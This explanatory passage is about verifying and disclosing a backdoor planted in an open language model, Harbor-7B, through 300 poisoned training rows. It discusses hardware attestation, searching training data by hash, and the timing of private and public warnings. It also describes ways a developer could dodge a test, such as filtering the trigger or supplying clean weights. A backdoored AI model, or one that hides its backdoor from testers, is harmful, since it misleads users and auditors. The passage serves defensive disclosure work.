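Checking is harder when the developer has not released the weights. The laboratory can send prompts through the developer's online service, but it can't tell whether a filter is hiding the backdoor. It could instead run the test on the developer's own computers under a confidentiality agreement, so that the developer keeps control of the weights. The developer might still supply a copy without the backdoor for the test. To rule that out, trusted hardware could sign a statement identifying the weights that produced the test answers, and the laboratory could compare it with a similar statement from the online service.

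The developer can also keep its training data private. The sender gives the developer the hashes of the 300 poisoned rows, and the developer searches its data for them and reports the number of matches. If others don't trust the developer to report honestly, the laboratory can run the search on the developer's computers and take away only the count.

None of this shows who planted the backdoor, and the developer may be as much a victim as the users. The warning should therefore name the affected files, and name a culprit only if there is separate evidence of who was responsible.

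### Private circulation or public notice?

Private circulation is quicker, because a small group can act on a warning before anyone has confirmed every detail. If the warning turns out to be wrong, the sender only has to correct a few dozen people. The sender can also give a private group the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne similarly want the government to classify the results of attack exercises at AI companies, so that these don't become a guide for attackers, and to share only anonymised lessons among the companies taking part.

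Speed matters because people keep downloading the model in the meantime, as they did with the ones that Malspark found.

The case for public notice is that nobody knows who has the model. People download open models without registering, rename them and build products on them, and most of these people do not belong to a sharing group. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because an accused developer cannot answer a warning it hasn't seen. A private group may also keep a warning to itself for months to spare a member embarrassment.

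For Harbor-7B, the sender could tell the platform first, so that it can disable the repository and keep a copy as evidence. The sender could then give the full record to a restricted group and, a few days later, publish the hashes and the remedy but not the trigger. Software companies often get about 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. That would be too long here, because the attacker already knows about the backdoor and users can protect themselves immediately by switching to another model.

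The sender would normally tell the developer before the public, and the developer could help find affected versions. But if the developer might be responsible for the backdoor, early notice would give it time to filter the trigger or replace the files. In that case, the sender should wait to tell the developer until the platform and an independent laboratory have their own copies of the files.
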